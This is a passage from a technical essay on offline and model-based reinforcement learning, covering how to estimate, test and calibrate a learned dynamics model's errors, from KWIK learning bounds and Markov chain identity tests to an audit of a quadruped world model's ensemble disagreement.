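where $s'$ is the recorded next state. If $w$ is the ratio between a policy's discounted visits and the recorded ones, and $V$ is that policy's value function in the model, then $\gamma\mathcal{L}$ is exactly the gap between the policy's return in the model and its real return. This is a version of the simulation lemma. Nobody knows the right $w$, so Voloshin and colleagues choose the model whose largest $|\mathcal{L}|$ over a whole class of weights and value functions is smallest.

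They prove that the policy trained in this model falls short of the best policy by at most $2\gamma$ times that largest loss. The bound requires the classes to contain the right weights and value functions for every candidate model. It also requires the recordings to contain every state-action pair that the policies in question can visit, so this method doesn't solve the problem of missing data.

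The learner averages the residuals before taking the absolute value, so random noise cancels as data accumulate. Real model errors can cancel too. If a model overrates left turns by 20 points and underrates right turns by 20, it predicts the correct return for a policy that turns both ways equally often. But it overrates a policy that only turns left, so the class of weights has to cover both policies.

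A large class of weights makes the loss very conservative when no available model is accurate everywhere. Dong, Flet-Berliac and colleagues therefore choose the model and the policy together in *Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Local Misspecification* (2022). A model can be wrong almost everywhere, as long as it is accurate along the path of the policy it evaluates.

Their example amounts to ten rooms and ten keys, where each key opens only the cabinet in its own room. The models are misspecified because they must give each key the same chance of success in every room. If the recordings contain every key equally often in every room, the best-fitting model gives each key a 10% chance everywhere. All plans then look equally good, so a learner that fits the model first has no basis for choosing one. But the plan "enter room 3 and use key 3" always works, and a model that gives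 key 3 a 100% chance in every room predicts this plan perfectly. The model's errors in the other nine rooms don't affect that prediction because the plan never enters them.

Dong and colleagues score each pair of model and policy by the policy's return in the model, minus two penalties. One is for value errors on the recorded data along the policy's path, and the other is for time spent where recordings are rare. "Room 1, key 3" paired with the same model scores badly, because the recordings show that key 3 fails in room 1. They prove that the policy in the highest-scoring pair does nearly as well as any rival for which at least one available model is accurate along the rival's path. But at $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards up to 1, the theorem multiplies the model error along that path by 6 million, about 300 times MOPO's multiplier. The algorithm also has to score every pair, so the sets of models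 and policies must both be small.

### Bounding the error in the value target

An ensemble or a predicted variance measures uncertainty about the next state. Talvitie, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *Bounding-Box Inference for Error-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show how relying on this measure can fail in a task called Go-Right. An agent walks ten steps down a corridor to try to win a prize. A status light changes in a pattern that depends on the last two steps, but the model reads only the current one, so it can't predict the light however much data it gets. The light hardly affects the value of an action in most places, but an agent that distrusted the model wherever the predicted state was uncertain distrusted it everywhere, and learned no faster than an agent without a model.

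Talvitie and colleagues next measured uncertainty in the value target. The agent sampled many rollouts, computed a target from each, and relied less on the model when the targets varied. This let the agent benefit from the model in the original task, where two lights show whether it has won. The team then raised the number of prize lights to ten. The model gave each light an independent one-in-three chance of being on, so it predicted a win with probability $1/3^{10}$. Nearly all the sampled rollouts missed the prize, so the targets agreed even though the model was badly wrong. Agents using this measure did worse than an agent without a model.

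*Bounding-box inference* replaces the predicted state with a box that gives the lowest and highest possible value of each variable. It then passes the whole box through the model, without sampling, to get the lowest and highest possible target. Outcomes count toward this range no matter how improbable they are under the model. Talvitie and colleagues report that the method reliably identified when the agent should use the model.

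The box can be too wide because it ignores relations between variables. If two lights are always on or off together, the box still includes the case where only one is on. The method also relies on the model to produce the right ranges, and it addresses model inadequacy, not missing data. It still produces an error estimate for every prediction, but the estimate measures the effect on the target instead of the error in the state.

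### Using real runs of the current policy

A learner that can still use the real system can measure the model's error where the current policy goes, as Ross and Bagnell's iterative method does. *On-Policy Model Errors in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) starts from a simple inequality. For a current policy $\pi$ and a new one $\pi'$,

$$J(\pi')-J(\pi)\;\ge\;\hat J(\pi')-\hat J(\pi)-\big|J(\pi')-\hat J(\pi')\big|-\big|J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi)\big| .$$

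If the model predicts an improvement of 5 points and its errors are 3 points for the new policy and 4 for the current one, the real change could be a loss of 2 points. The paper's *on-policy corrections* are designed to eliminate the error for the current policy. That would guarantee a gain of at least 2 points if the other two numbers stayed the same.

A correction of this kind is easy to construct for a deterministic system. The current policy is run once on the real system, and the difference between the real next state and the model's prediction from the real current state is recorded at every step. Later rollouts from the same start add each recorded difference to the model's prediction at the same step. With this correction, a rollout of the current policy reproduces the real run exactly. For a slightly different policy, the model only has to predict how the change alters the recorded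 run. Some error remains for the new policy, and it can be large if that policy visits states far from the recorded run.

Jiang (2018), in *PAC Reinforcement Learning with an Imperfect Model*, studies how much less real data a learner needs if it first trains in a good simulator. According to *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021), Jiang measures the simulator's quality by the number of state-action pairs where it differs from reality. Jiang proposes two algorithms that need only a polynomial amount of real data, regardless of the number of states and actions, whereas the counting bounds require samples for every pair.

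Having few wrong pairs is not enough for such a result. Suppose a corridor has 1,000 doors and the simulator predicts no reward behind any of them, but one hides a reward. The simulator is wrong about only one pair, yet the learner has to open about 500 doors on average to find the reward.

This case can't arise if the simulator never underrates a policy, before or after corrections. Take a deterministic system with five wrong pairs. The learner runs the simulator's best policy on the real system and corrects every pair where the outcome differs from the prediction. Each run that doesn't go as predicted exposes at least one wrong pair, so this can happen at most five times. By the sixth run at the latest, the policy earns exactly what the simulator predicted. No other policy can do better, because the simulator ranked this one best and doesn't underrate any of the others. The six-run limit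 holds regardless of the number of states.

This kind of result suits a hand-built simulator that lacks one feature, such as a patch of ice. A neural network is usually slightly wrong at almost every state-action pair, so the count of wrong pairs is useful only if one can ignore small errors.

### What the tuning weight has to supply

The main objection to COMBO and RAMBO is that they hide an error estimate in the weights $\beta$ and $\lambda$. Their formulas support this objection, because both depend on a pair's *share* of the recordings, not on the number of recordings. COMBO subtracts $1.67\,\beta$ for a slip whether the 1% share is ten slips or ten million, although the model should predict slips much better in the second case. In the RAMBO example, the model predicts a fall two times in three even if the robot stayed up in every one of five million recorded visits, as long as those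 visits are 0.5% of the data. Someone therefore has to set the weight lower when data are plentiful or the model is good.

COMBO's lower bound also requires a $\beta$ that matches the model's error. At $\gamma=0.99$, with rewards between 0 and 1, an average total variation error of 0.01 along the rollouts can inflate the target by about 1 point per step. The penalty in the example averages $0.35\,\beta$, so $\beta$ has to be around 3. An error of 0.1 would require a $\beta$ of about 30, so choosing $\beta$ amounts to assuming an average model error.

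The choice of the weight $\beta$ has large effects. On one data set for a two-legged walker, COMBO scored 1.9 with $\beta=0.5$ and 81.9 with $\beta=5$. On a data set for the hopping robot, the smaller weight did better, scoring 89.5 compared with 28.3 for the larger.

Yu and colleagues can reply that a single number is much easier to choose than an error estimate at every state, and that MOPO needs both. They also choose this number without real trials, by taking the setting that gives the lowest average critic value on rollouts relative to the average on recordings. This rule picked the better value of $\beta$ on all nine data sets for which they report both. The reply is strong, but the nine data sets involve only three simulated robots, and there is no proof that the rule works in general.

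When the task changes, COMBO needs to retrain only its critic and policy, because its dynamics model doesn't depend on the reward. RAMBO's final model does depend on the old task, because adversarial training distorted it to make one policy perform worse. If a new task rewards the robot for lying down, a model that exaggerates falls is too optimistic, and the user has to return to the model from before that training. Value-aware models also depend on the old task. For example, if the robot must now stop at a charging station 5.0 metres away, Model A's one-metre error determines whether it succeeds.

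Voloshin and colleagues include the value functions of many tasks and the weights of many policies in their classes. This works as long as the classes stay limited. If they contain every bounded value function and, for each recorded pair, a weighting that puts all the weight on that pair, the largest loss is again the worst-case total variation error times the range of values. The advantage over pointwise estimation comes from knowing in advance which tasks and policies matter.

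Some uses of a learned model require an error estimate at particular states, regardless of how the policy was trained. Berkenkamp and colleagues need one to certify that a step is safe and to decide where to take the next measurement. An operator can't use COMBO's lower bound on the average return from the starting states to decide whether to stop a robot that is about to walk onto ice. Defenders of COMBO can accept this, since they claim only that training a policy doesn't require such an estimate.

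## How much data an error estimate needs

People disagree about how much data it takes to estimate a model's error at a particular state. Some hold that checking a prediction should take less data than learning to make it. Others answer that estimating the error at a state requires knowing what really happens there, and anyone who knows that can correct the model. Both sides have theorems, but these concern different questions about the error, and the amounts of data required differ by factors of thousands.

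### Learners that may never be wrong

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) sets the strictest standard. In its KWIK framework (the initials of the title), an opponent picks a true rule from a class that the learner knows, then picks inputs one at a time. For each input, the learner either makes a prediction or answers "don't know". The run fails if any prediction is off by more than $\epsilon$, and the probability of a failed run may be at most $\delta$. After a "don't know", the learner observes the outcome, possibly with noise. The learner's data requirement is the largest number of "don't know" answers that the opponent can force.

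A policy in training changes which situations occur, so Li, Littman and Walsh ask for a guarantee that holds for every sequence of situations, even one that an opponent chooses. R-max fits this framework, with each visit to an unknown state-action pair counting as a "don't know".

Suppose a robot falls exactly when certain conditions all hold at once, out of 20 yes-or-no conditions such as a wet floor, a heavy load or a low battery. This is an AND-rule, and the learner doesn't know which conditions are in it. An ordinary learner can start by assuming that all 20 are, and predict "no fall" unless all of them hold. Its only possible mistake is an unexpected fall. After each one, it drops every condition that was absent, which is at least one, so it makes at most 20 mistakes. (The paper gives $n+1$ for $n$ conditions, which is the count if the rule may also require some conditions to be absent.)

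There are 184,756 situations in which exactly ten of the 20 conditions hold. If the robot stays up in all of them, a learner that may never err still has to answer "don't know" each time it sees a new one. The rule "these ten conditions together cause a fall" predicts a fall in that situation and in none of the others, so the earlier observations don't rule it out. The rule that requires all 20 conditions also fits those observations, but it predicts no fall.

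Li, Littman and Walsh state a weaker lower bound, of order $2^{n/2}$, which is about 1,000 here. The worst case is higher than 184,756. If the opponent presents the situations in order, from the one with no conditions up to those with 19, the same argument works for each, and the count reaches $2^{20}-1=1{,}048{,}575$. Only the situation with all 20 conditions adds nothing to the count, because every rule predicts a fall there.

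The ordinary learner has no better information. It predicts "no fall" a million times and is nearly always right, but it has no data that would prove it right beforehand. It makes 20 mistakes in becoming accurate, whereas a learner that must know each prediction is accurate needs a million trials.

If a robot's situations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, and not arranged by an opponent, a standard bound makes 1,686 observations enough. With 95% confidence, any AND-rule that fits them all is wrong in at most 1% of new situations from that distribution. The bound does not apply to the situations reached by a policy that gains from the model's errors, because such a policy will steer toward the 1%, much as the opponent does.

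### Where KWIK learning is cheap

A simple method that Li, Littman and Walsh call the enumeration algorithm needs at most 1,048,575 "don't know" answers here. It keeps every rule that fits the data so far. If all the remaining rules predict the same outcome for an input, it returns that prediction. Otherwise it answers "don't know", observes the outcome and discards the rules that were wrong. Each "don't know" eliminates at least one rule, so for a class of $|H|$ rules the algorithm gives at most $|H|-1$ such answers when there is no noise.

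This method measures disagreement in an ensemble that contains every rule in the class that still fits the data. If the class contains the true rule, a prediction on which all the members agree must be correct. Agreement among five networks doesn't guarantee this, because the true rule may not be one of the five.

The number of possible rules matters more than the number of inputs. In one of the paper's examples, one unknown patron of a bar starts fights and another prevents them. With 20 patrons there are about a million possible groups, as many as there were situations for the robot. But there are only $20\times19=380$ ways to assign the two roles, so the learner needs at most 379 "don't know" answers to identify both patrons.

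Linear rules also need little data. In another example, an agent travels through a network of roads, and the cost of each road is a fixed weighted sum of three known features. The agent has seen that a road with features $(1,1,1)$ costs 3 and one with $(1,0,0)$ costs 1. It can deduce by subtraction that $(0,1,1)$ costs 2, but it can't determine the cost of $(0,0,1)$. A regression that fits the data with all weights equal to 1 would put that cost at 1. The agent would then keep taking a route that costs 13 and never discover that an untried one costs 12. A KWIK learner outputs "don't know" for $(0,0,1)$, which gives the agent a reason to try it.

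The table gives some of the paper's upper bounds, leaving out constants and logarithms in the last two rows.

| What the learner has to learn | "Don't know" answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One probability | $\frac{1}{2\epsilon^2}\ln\frac2\delta$ | 18,445 for $\epsilon=0.01$ and 95% confidence |
| Distance to an unknown point in $d$ dimensions, no noise | $d+1$ | 58 for $d=57$ |
| Linear function of $d$ inputs, no noise | $d$ | 57 |
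| Linear function of $d$ inputs, with noise | $d^3/\epsilon^4$ | 1.9 billion for $d=57$, $\epsilon=0.1$ |
| All transition probabilities for $n$ states and $m$ actions | $n^2m/\epsilon^2$ | 400 million for $n=100$, $m=4$, $\epsilon=0.01$ |

For a table of transition probabilities, the KWIK learner counts outcomes until every frequency is accurate. Estimating the error in this case takes as much data as learning the dynamics, because the learner uses the same method for both. In the linear case, noise greatly increases the data needed, although $d^3/\epsilon^4$ is only an upper bound on the amount.

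Li, Littman and Walsh also show how to learn when there are several possible model classes and only one contains the true model. Their method runs one KWIK learner per class and outputs "don't know" whenever the learners' predictions differ by more than $\epsilon$. It adds up each learner's squared errors on those occasions until it can tell which to discard. For $k$ classes, this adds about $k/\epsilon^2$ "don't know" answers, up to logarithmic factors.

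All these bounds assume that some class contains the true rule. If none does, the learner can become certain of a wrong answer, as the straight line fitted to $|x|$ did. Li, Littman and Walsh left that case open. In *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, Szita and Szepesvári (2011) define a version of KWIK learning that tolerates a non-zero approximation error, and show that an efficient model learner of this kind still gives an efficient reinforcement learning algorithm. They also find that learning can be "substantially slower" than in the original framework, even for simple problems. This harder case includes neural network models of legged robots, because the network almost certainly can't represent the true dynamics exactly.

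### What a few mistakes buy

Most of the million "don't know" answers are needed only because the learner isn't allowed any mistakes. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum) shows that a learner allowed $k$ mistakes needs to answer "don't know" at most $(k+1)\,|H|^{1/(k+1)}$ times.

A learner that starts with $2^{20}$ AND-rules and is allowed one mistake keeps every rule that fits the data and compares their predictions on each input. If fewer than 1,024 rules are in the minority, it predicts the majority outcome. Otherwise it answers "don't know", and the observed outcome eliminates at least 1,024 rules, so this can happen at most 1,024 times. If a prediction is wrong, the true rule was in the minority, so fewer than 1,024 rules remain. The learner then switches to the enumeration algorithm, which answers "don't know" fewer than 1,024 more times.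 The total is at most 2,048 "don't know" answers.

| Mistakes allowed | "Don't know" answers, at most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048,575 |
| 1 | 2,048 |
| 2 | 304 |
| 4 | 80 |
| 6 | 30 |
| 10 | 20 |
| 20 | 0 |

The voting method must track every rule, which is feasible for a million rules but not for all the rules that 100 conditions can form. The figures for six and ten mistakes come from faster algorithms that Sayedi and colleagues designed for OR-rules. Swapping yes and no turns an OR-rule into an AND-rule, so the same figures apply to AND-rules.

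This is a strong reply to the KWIK lower bound, at least for a learner on the real system. For most robots, one unexpected fall is acceptable if it avoids a million trials. The reply is weaker for offline learning. The learner in this framework receives the true outcome after every prediction, so it corrects each mistake and never repeats it. In an imagined rollout, the mistake isn't corrected, and the policy can return to it thousands of times. An offline learner also can't run a trial after answering "don't know", so it can't resolve any situation that its existing data leave uncertain.

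### Checking a model and measuring its error

The results so far are for methods that must judge every prediction. Judging one predicted distribution as a whole takes much less data. The table covers a single state and action with $d$ possible next states, where $\epsilon$ is an L1 distance, and omits constant factors.

| Task | Samples | For $d=10{,}000$, $\epsilon=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Tell whether the model is exactly right or wrong by at least $\epsilon$ | $\sqrt d/\epsilon^2$ | 10,000 |
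| Estimate the model's distance from the truth to within $\epsilon$ | $d/(\epsilon^2\ln d)$ | 109,000 |
| Learn the distribution to within $\epsilon$ | $d/\epsilon^2$ | 1,000,000 |

Testing needs so few samples because it can rely on coincidences, which are pairs of samples with the same outcome. For a model that assigns equal probability to all $d$ outcomes, the test draws $n$ samples and counts the matching pairs. There are about $n^2/2$ pairs, and each matches with probability $\sum_i p_i^2$. That equals $1/d$ if the model is right and, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, is at least $(1+\epsilon^2)/d$ if the model is wrong by $\epsilon$ or more. With 50,000 samples and the numbers in the table, we expect about 125,000 matches if the model is correct and at least 126,250 if it is wrong. The standard deviation is about 350, so a threshold halfway between these counts classifies the model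 correctly about 95% of the time.

Each outcome occurs only about five times in those 50,000 samples, so the estimate of each probability is uncertain by almost half its value. The test uses only one total, so it doesn't require accurate estimates of the individual probabilities. Learning the distribution to an average error of 0.1 would take about 640,000 samples.

Measuring the distance is harder because the obvious method, which compares the observed frequencies with the model's probabilities, counts sampling noise as model error. With 100,000 samples, a perfect model over 10,000 equally likely outcomes would appear to be off by about 0.25. Jiao, Han and Weissman (2017), in *Minimax Estimation of the $L_1$ Distance*, trace the difficulty to the kink in $|p-q|$ where the two probabilities are equal. Near the kink, their method replaces the absolute value with a polynomial that can be estimated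 without bias. With $n$ samples, it does about as well as the obvious method does with $n\ln n$ samples, and no method can do substantially better in the worst case.

They also prove that a method can't match this performance in the worst case if it first estimates the distribution without regard to the model and then computes its distance from the model. Estimating error is therefore a different task from learning the dynamics. It needs less data, but only by a factor logarithmic in the number of outcomes, which is about nine for 10,000 outcomes.

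For continuous outcomes, even that reduction in data can disappear. Jiao and colleagues cite a result that, for any sample size and any method, there are pairs of unknown distributions for which the estimated total variation distance is off by almost 0.5 on average, so in the worst case always guessing 0.5 does about as well. The quadruped's next state is continuous, so measuring its model's total variation error requires some assumption about smoothness.

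### How much error a test can tolerate

The cheap test has an obvious weakness for anyone with a learned model: the model is never exactly right. A test for equality may reject a model that is wrong by a harmless 0.001. The useful question is whether the error is below some acceptable level $\epsilon_1$ or above some unacceptable level $\epsilon_2$. Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing*, show that this takes at most about

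$$\frac{\sqrt d}{\epsilon_2^2}+d\,\max\left\{\frac{\epsilon_1}{\epsilon_2^2},\Big(\frac{\epsilon_1}{\epsilon_2^2}\Big)^2\right\}$$

samples, and that the second term can't shrink by more than a factor of about $\ln d$. With 10,000 outcomes and $\epsilon_2=0.1$, the formula gives 10,000 samples for an acceptable error of zero, 20,000 for 0.01, 50,000 for 0.02 and 260,000 for 0.05. A tolerance of 0.01 thus adds only a constant factor. Earlier analyses had guaranteed a tolerance of only 0.001 at this price.

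The number of samples needed depends on how one measures the acceptable error. According to *Which Distribution Distances are Sublinearly Testable?* (2017), a test can accept every model within $\epsilon^2/4$ of the truth in *chi-squared distance* with the original $\sqrt d/\epsilon^2$ samples. This distance divides each squared difference by the model's own probability. If a model puts the chance of a fall at 0.0001 and the true chance is 0.01, the fall contributes only 0.01 to the L1 distance but 0.98 to the chi-squared distance, and the limit for $\epsilon=0.1$ is 0.0025. The test may therefore reject a model that badly underestimates the chance of a fall, but a robot's owner would probably not want that model accepted anyway.

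A tolerant test would suit MOReL, which needs a yes-or-no answer on whether the error at each pair is at most $\alpha$. For 100 states and the total variation error of 0.0005 that earlier examples required (0.001 in L1 distance), the formula gives about 10 million samples for the test, compared with 100 million for learning the distribution, or 145 million with the constants from the counting bound.

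But the model has to pass the test. With that many samples, the test is guaranteed to accept a model only if its L1 error is about 0.0003 or less, and learning such a model from counts takes around a billion samples. Someone with a billion samples doesn't need the test, so it saves data only when the model comes from somewhere else, such as physics, an established simulator or data from another robot of the same type. I think this settles much of the argument in the tabular case: checking a model takes fewer samples than learning one, but this mostly helps people who already have a good model.

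### Tests on one long recording

Those results assume independent samples from one state, but a robot produces a single sequence of states. If the policy is fixed, that sequence is a *Markov chain*, in which the distribution of the next state depends only on the current state.

Wolfer and Kontorovich (2019), in *Minimax Testing of Identity to a Reference Ergodic Markov Chain*, test whether a recorded sequence comes from a given model. Their procedure first compares the number of visits to each state with what the model predicts, and rejects the model if any count is off by more than half. It then collects the transitions out of each state and runs an ordinary test on them. The model passes only if every state does. For $d$ states, the test needs a sequence of about

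$$\frac{1}{\pi_\star}\max\left\{\frac{\sqrt d}{\epsilon^2},\,t_{\text{mix}}\right\}$$

steps, up to logarithms. Here $\pi_\star$ is the share of time that the model spends in its rarest state, and $t_{\text{mix}}$ is its mixing time, roughly the number of steps until the starting state no longer matters. Learning the chain takes the same expression with $d$ in place of $\sqrt d$. The table uses 100 states and $\epsilon=0.1$, again without constants.

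| Chain | Steps to test | Steps to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Rarest state 1% of the time, mixing time 50 | 100,000 | 1 million |
| Rarest state 1%, mixing time 20,000 | 2 million | 2 million |
| Rarest state 0.01%, mixing time 50 | 10 million | 100 million |

At 50 steps a second, these tests take 33 minutes, 11 hours and 2.3 days. Testing has no advantage when the chain mixes slowly, because most of the time is spent waiting for the system to visit every state. Rare states increase both data requirements in proportion. Wolfer and Kontorovich prove nearly matching lower bounds, so no test could use much less data in the worst case. The test assumes nothing about the true system except that it has the same set of states.

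A more basic problem is that a recording can't show errors in states it never reaches. *Testing Symmetric Markov Chains From a Single Trajectory* (Daskalakis, Dikkala and Gravin, 2017) gives an example with seven states in two groups, where the system can't move between the groups. If the model is wrong about only one group and the recording starts in the other, the error never shows up, however long the recording runs. The real quadruped's recordings have a similar gap in practice, since the robot never fell during the hour of walking.

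To deal with this, Daskalakis and colleagues use a distance that is zero when a recording could miss the difference forever. It measures how quickly sequences from the two chains become distinguishable as they get longer. For symmetric chains, where moving from state $i$ to state $j$ is as likely as moving from $j$ to $i$, their test needs about $d/\epsilon$ steps plus a term for the time it takes to reach the states. Their $\epsilon$ measures something different from Wolfer and Kontorovich's, so the two counts aren't directly comparable. A model that passes this test can still have large errors in states the recording can't reach, which a new policy might exploit.

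*Identity Testing of Reversible Markov Chains* (Fried and Wolfer, 2021) extends the approach to reversible chains, which look statistically the same when played backwards. The test takes about $1/(\epsilon^4\pi_\star)$ steps and assumes that every state's long-run share of time is within a factor of $1\pm\epsilon/2$ of the model's, or within 5% for $\epsilon=0.1$. Under a mild restriction, *A Geometric Reduction Approach for Identity Testing of Reversible Markov Chains* (2023) achieves the best known number of steps by converting a reversible chain into a symmetric one with more states. A walking robot isn't reversible, though, because its gait looks different played backwards. Wolfer and Kontorovich's test doesn't require reversibility, but it does require a finite list of states that the model visits regularly.

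### Failures that held-out data miss

Held-out data can be used to estimate the share of transitions where the model's prediction is off by more than some limit. This requires only a bound for a single probability, not a list of states. With 18,445 independent held-out transitions, the estimate is within 0.01 of the true share at 95% confidence, whether the system has two state variables or 45. Certifying errors from smoothness instead requires a number of points that grows exponentially with the number of variables.

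Rare errors are the hard case because a held-out sample may contain none of them. If a share $p$ of transitions have large errors, the chance that $n$ independent held-out transitions include none is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% at about $p=3/n$. If 10,000 held-out transitions show no large errors, the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate is therefore about 0.0003.

For the policy that collected the data, a rate of 0.0003 means one large error in about 3,300 steps, or roughly one a minute at 50 steps a second. A new policy that visits the states with these errors 100 times as often would have a rate of 0.03 and could encounter six large errors in 200 steps, or four seconds of walking. The held-out data don't show this higher rate, and no method can guarantee useful coverage at every state from such data alone.

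To bound the rate of large errors under the new policy below $r$, when that policy visits the bad states $c$ times as often, takes about $3c/r$ clean transitions. For an expected 0.05 large errors in 200 steps with $c=100$, that is 1.2 million transitions, or 6.7 hours of recording, which is practical for many robots. But $c$, like Ross and Bagnell's mismatch factor, depends on a policy that doesn't exist yet during data collection.

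The formula also applies only to independent observations. If only whole runs are independent, an hour of data from 60 one-minute runs provides just 60 observations. Even if none of them contains a large error, large errors could still occur in about 5% of runs.

### Certifying a return instead of every prediction

A guarantee about a policy's return doesn't require knowing the model's error at every state, or even having accurate transition probabilities. In the simulation lemma, the only error that matters at each state-action pair is $G$, the error in the predicted *value* of the next state, which is a single number however many next states there are.

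Suppose someone fixes a policy before collecting data. Its real value function $V^\pi$ is then a fixed function, with values between 0 and 100 for $\gamma=0.99$. The average of $V^\pi$ over $n$ observed next states is an ordinary average of independent numbers. Nobody has to know $V^\pi$ for this, because the argument only needs its range. To keep the gap in return within 5 points, $|G|$ may be at most $5\times0.01/0.99\approx0.05$. Hoeffding's inequality then requires

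$$n=\frac{100^2}{2\times0.0505^2}\,\ln\frac{2\times100}{0.05}\approx16\text{ million}$$

samples for each of 100 states, at 95% confidence overall. The counting bound requires about 150 million. The number of possible next states, which dominated the counting bound, has disappeared from the formula.

The worst case can improve further, because value can't be highly uncertain at every step. The return lies between 0 and 100, so its variance is at most 2,500. That variance is also the discounted sum of the variances that the individual steps contribute, so if some steps contribute a lot, others must contribute little. Azar, Munos and Kappen used this in 2013 to show that estimating the best policy's value to within $\epsilon$ takes on the order of

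$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\epsilon^2}$$

samples per pair, up to logarithms, and that no method can do better. For a tolerance of 5 points, this is 40,000 before constants and logarithms. On the same footing, the count-based route takes 100 million.

The calculation with Hoeffding's inequality fails for a policy learned from the samples, because the policy, and therefore $V^\pi$, depends on them. A bound that holds for every policy at once would avoid this problem, but with four actions in each of 100 states there are $4^{100}$ policies, and the bound would require 290 million samples per pair, more than counting requires. Agarwal, Kakade and Yang showed in 2020 that such a bound is unnecessary, because a policy trained in the model built from the samples is near-optimal in the real system with the same order of samples as in Azar and colleagues' bound.

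A learner with access to the real system can estimate one policy's return with even less data by running the policy. Returns lie between 0 and 100, so 738 independent runs give the average return to within 5 points at 95% confidence. Stopping each run after 460 steps adds at most 1 point of error. The total is about 340,000 transitions, or less than two hours of walking, and it doesn't depend on the number of states.

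These results show that a learner whose only goal is a good return should not use its data to estimate pointwise error. Like COMBO's lower bound, they don't help an operator decide whether the next step is safe. The 40,000 figure also assumes that someone can put the system into every state and try every action there as often as necessary. An offline learner has only its recordings, and the dynamics model was supposed to avoid the need to run a new policy 738 times to find out whether it falls.

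## Whether the estimates match the real error

Nobody has proved that ensemble disagreement bounds a neural network's error, with any amount of data, so users have to check it against real errors. They can do this when a physics simulator stands in for the real system, because the simulator can compute the true outcome of any step the model predicts. Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) checked six estimates this way in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, and the best ranked errors fairly well. Later work on a walking robot and on models that learn from images found larger problems.

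### Six estimates from the same ensemble

Two of the six estimates are the formulas from MOPO and MOReL. A third is the standard deviation of all the members' predictions pooled together,

$$u=\sqrt{\frac1B\sum_i\sigma_i^2+\frac1B\sum_i(\mu_i-\bar\mu)^2},$$

which combines the predicted noise with the disagreement, and a fourth is its square. The last two compare the members' full probability distributions.

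Lu and colleagues first trained models on one D4RL data set and tested them on recordings of the same robot under other policies. Their second test is closer to actual policy training. They trained policies in the model without any penalty, picked the five whose imagined returns were most inflated, and replayed the imagined steps in the true simulator. The table gives the rank correlation of each estimate with the true squared error.

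| Estimate | Half-cheetah, other recordings | Half-cheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, other recordings | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOPO | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| MOReL | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Pooled standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Variance of log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| One member against the rest | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

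On half-cheetah, the better estimates' correlation with the real error fell from about 0.8 to about 0.6 for the policies that a penalty is supposed to restrain. MOPO's estimate still predicted the error better here than in the COMBO team's comparison, where it did poorly.

Large errors were harder to pick out. In tests by Lu and colleagues, the pooled standard deviation was higher for one of the worst 1% of steps than for an ordinary step 93% of the time. But such steps are rare, so most alarms were false. Averaged over alarm thresholds, only about a quarter of the flagged steps were among the worst 1%.

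The better estimates also tracked the model's error more closely than they tracked distance from the recordings. That is an advantage over COMBO's penalty, which does not account for the model's error.

These correlations test only how well the estimates rank errors, but the comparison also showed that the estimates' scale can depend on the size of the ensemble. Estimates that take a maximum, such as MOPO's and MOReL's, tend to grow as members are added, so a penalty weight chosen for four members may be wrong for twelve.

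Lu and colleagues report that errors along a rollout came in spikes and did not necessarily build up. This is partly because of how they measured error. At each step, they copied the model's imagined state into the true simulator and compared the next state from the simulator with the one from the model. This measured only the error added at that step and left out error carried over from earlier steps.

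### A hundred steps with the walking robot

Singh also measured the inherited error, in a November 2026 audit of the dynamics model that Li and colleagues released for the quadruped ANYmal D, including the five-headed version behind RWM-U. Singh rebuilt the model and checked that its outputs, losses and gradients matched the released code exactly. The released recording holds 200 seconds of simulated trotting on flat ground, split into ten episodes. This is enough for 20 non-overlapping rollouts of 368 steps, or 7.4 seconds each.

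At a horizon of 100 steps, the heads' disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the error. Li and colleagues' evidence did not rule out that disagreement merely grows with the number of steps, but in the audit, disagreement ranked errors better than the step number did at every horizon from 8 steps on. With the rollout and the step number held fixed, the correlation was still 0.42 (95% interval 0.32 to 0.58). Disagreement therefore helps identify bad predictions, although much of the 0.90 correlation comes from differences between rollouts or between early and late steps.

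The disagreement was far too small to match the real error. At 100 steps, only 4.6% of outcomes fell within one standard deviation of the prediction, instead of the expected 68%. To reach 68%, a user would have to multiply the disagreement by 6.6 at one step ahead, by 31 at 100 steps and by 42 at 368 steps. A penalty weight that is right for the first step is therefore 4.7 times too small at step 100.

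All these figures may flatter the model. No released file records which data trained it, so the ten episodes may have been among them.

Singh also found that the released code subtracts the standard deviation of the heads' predictions, whereas the RWM-U paper uses the variance. The first author confirmed that the code matches what the team intended. With the standard deviation, the stumble's penalty in the earlier example would be twice the slip's instead of four times.

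### Why the disagreement is too small

The heads' disagreement underestimates the real error for three reasons, one of which is already present at the first step, before any error can accumulate. The squared error at that step was 174 times what the disagreement implied, or about 13 times before squaring, so the heads shared nearly all of their error. In ensembles that Singh trained from scratch, the squared error was 7.6 times what the disagreement implied.

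The heads are also too similar, because 89% of each head's parameters are in the recurrent network they all share. Five separately trained networks were twice as well calibrated at 100 steps, but still far too confident.

The third cause is that all five heads restart from the same averaged state at every step. When Singh let each head continue from its own predictions, coverage at 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%. This closed three quarters of the gap on a logarithmic scale, which is equivalent to reducing a hundredfold shortfall to a threefold one.

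Held-out data can correct some of the remaining mismatch between estimated and real error. Singh fitted one multiplier for the error estimates at each horizon, using nine episodes, and tested it on the tenth. Coverage at one standard deviation was within ten points of 68% at all six horizons. At two standard deviations, coverage at 100 steps was 84%, against a target of 95%, because very large errors were more common than in a Gaussian distribution. For models tested on episodes they had never seen, the multipliers were often wrong in individual cases.

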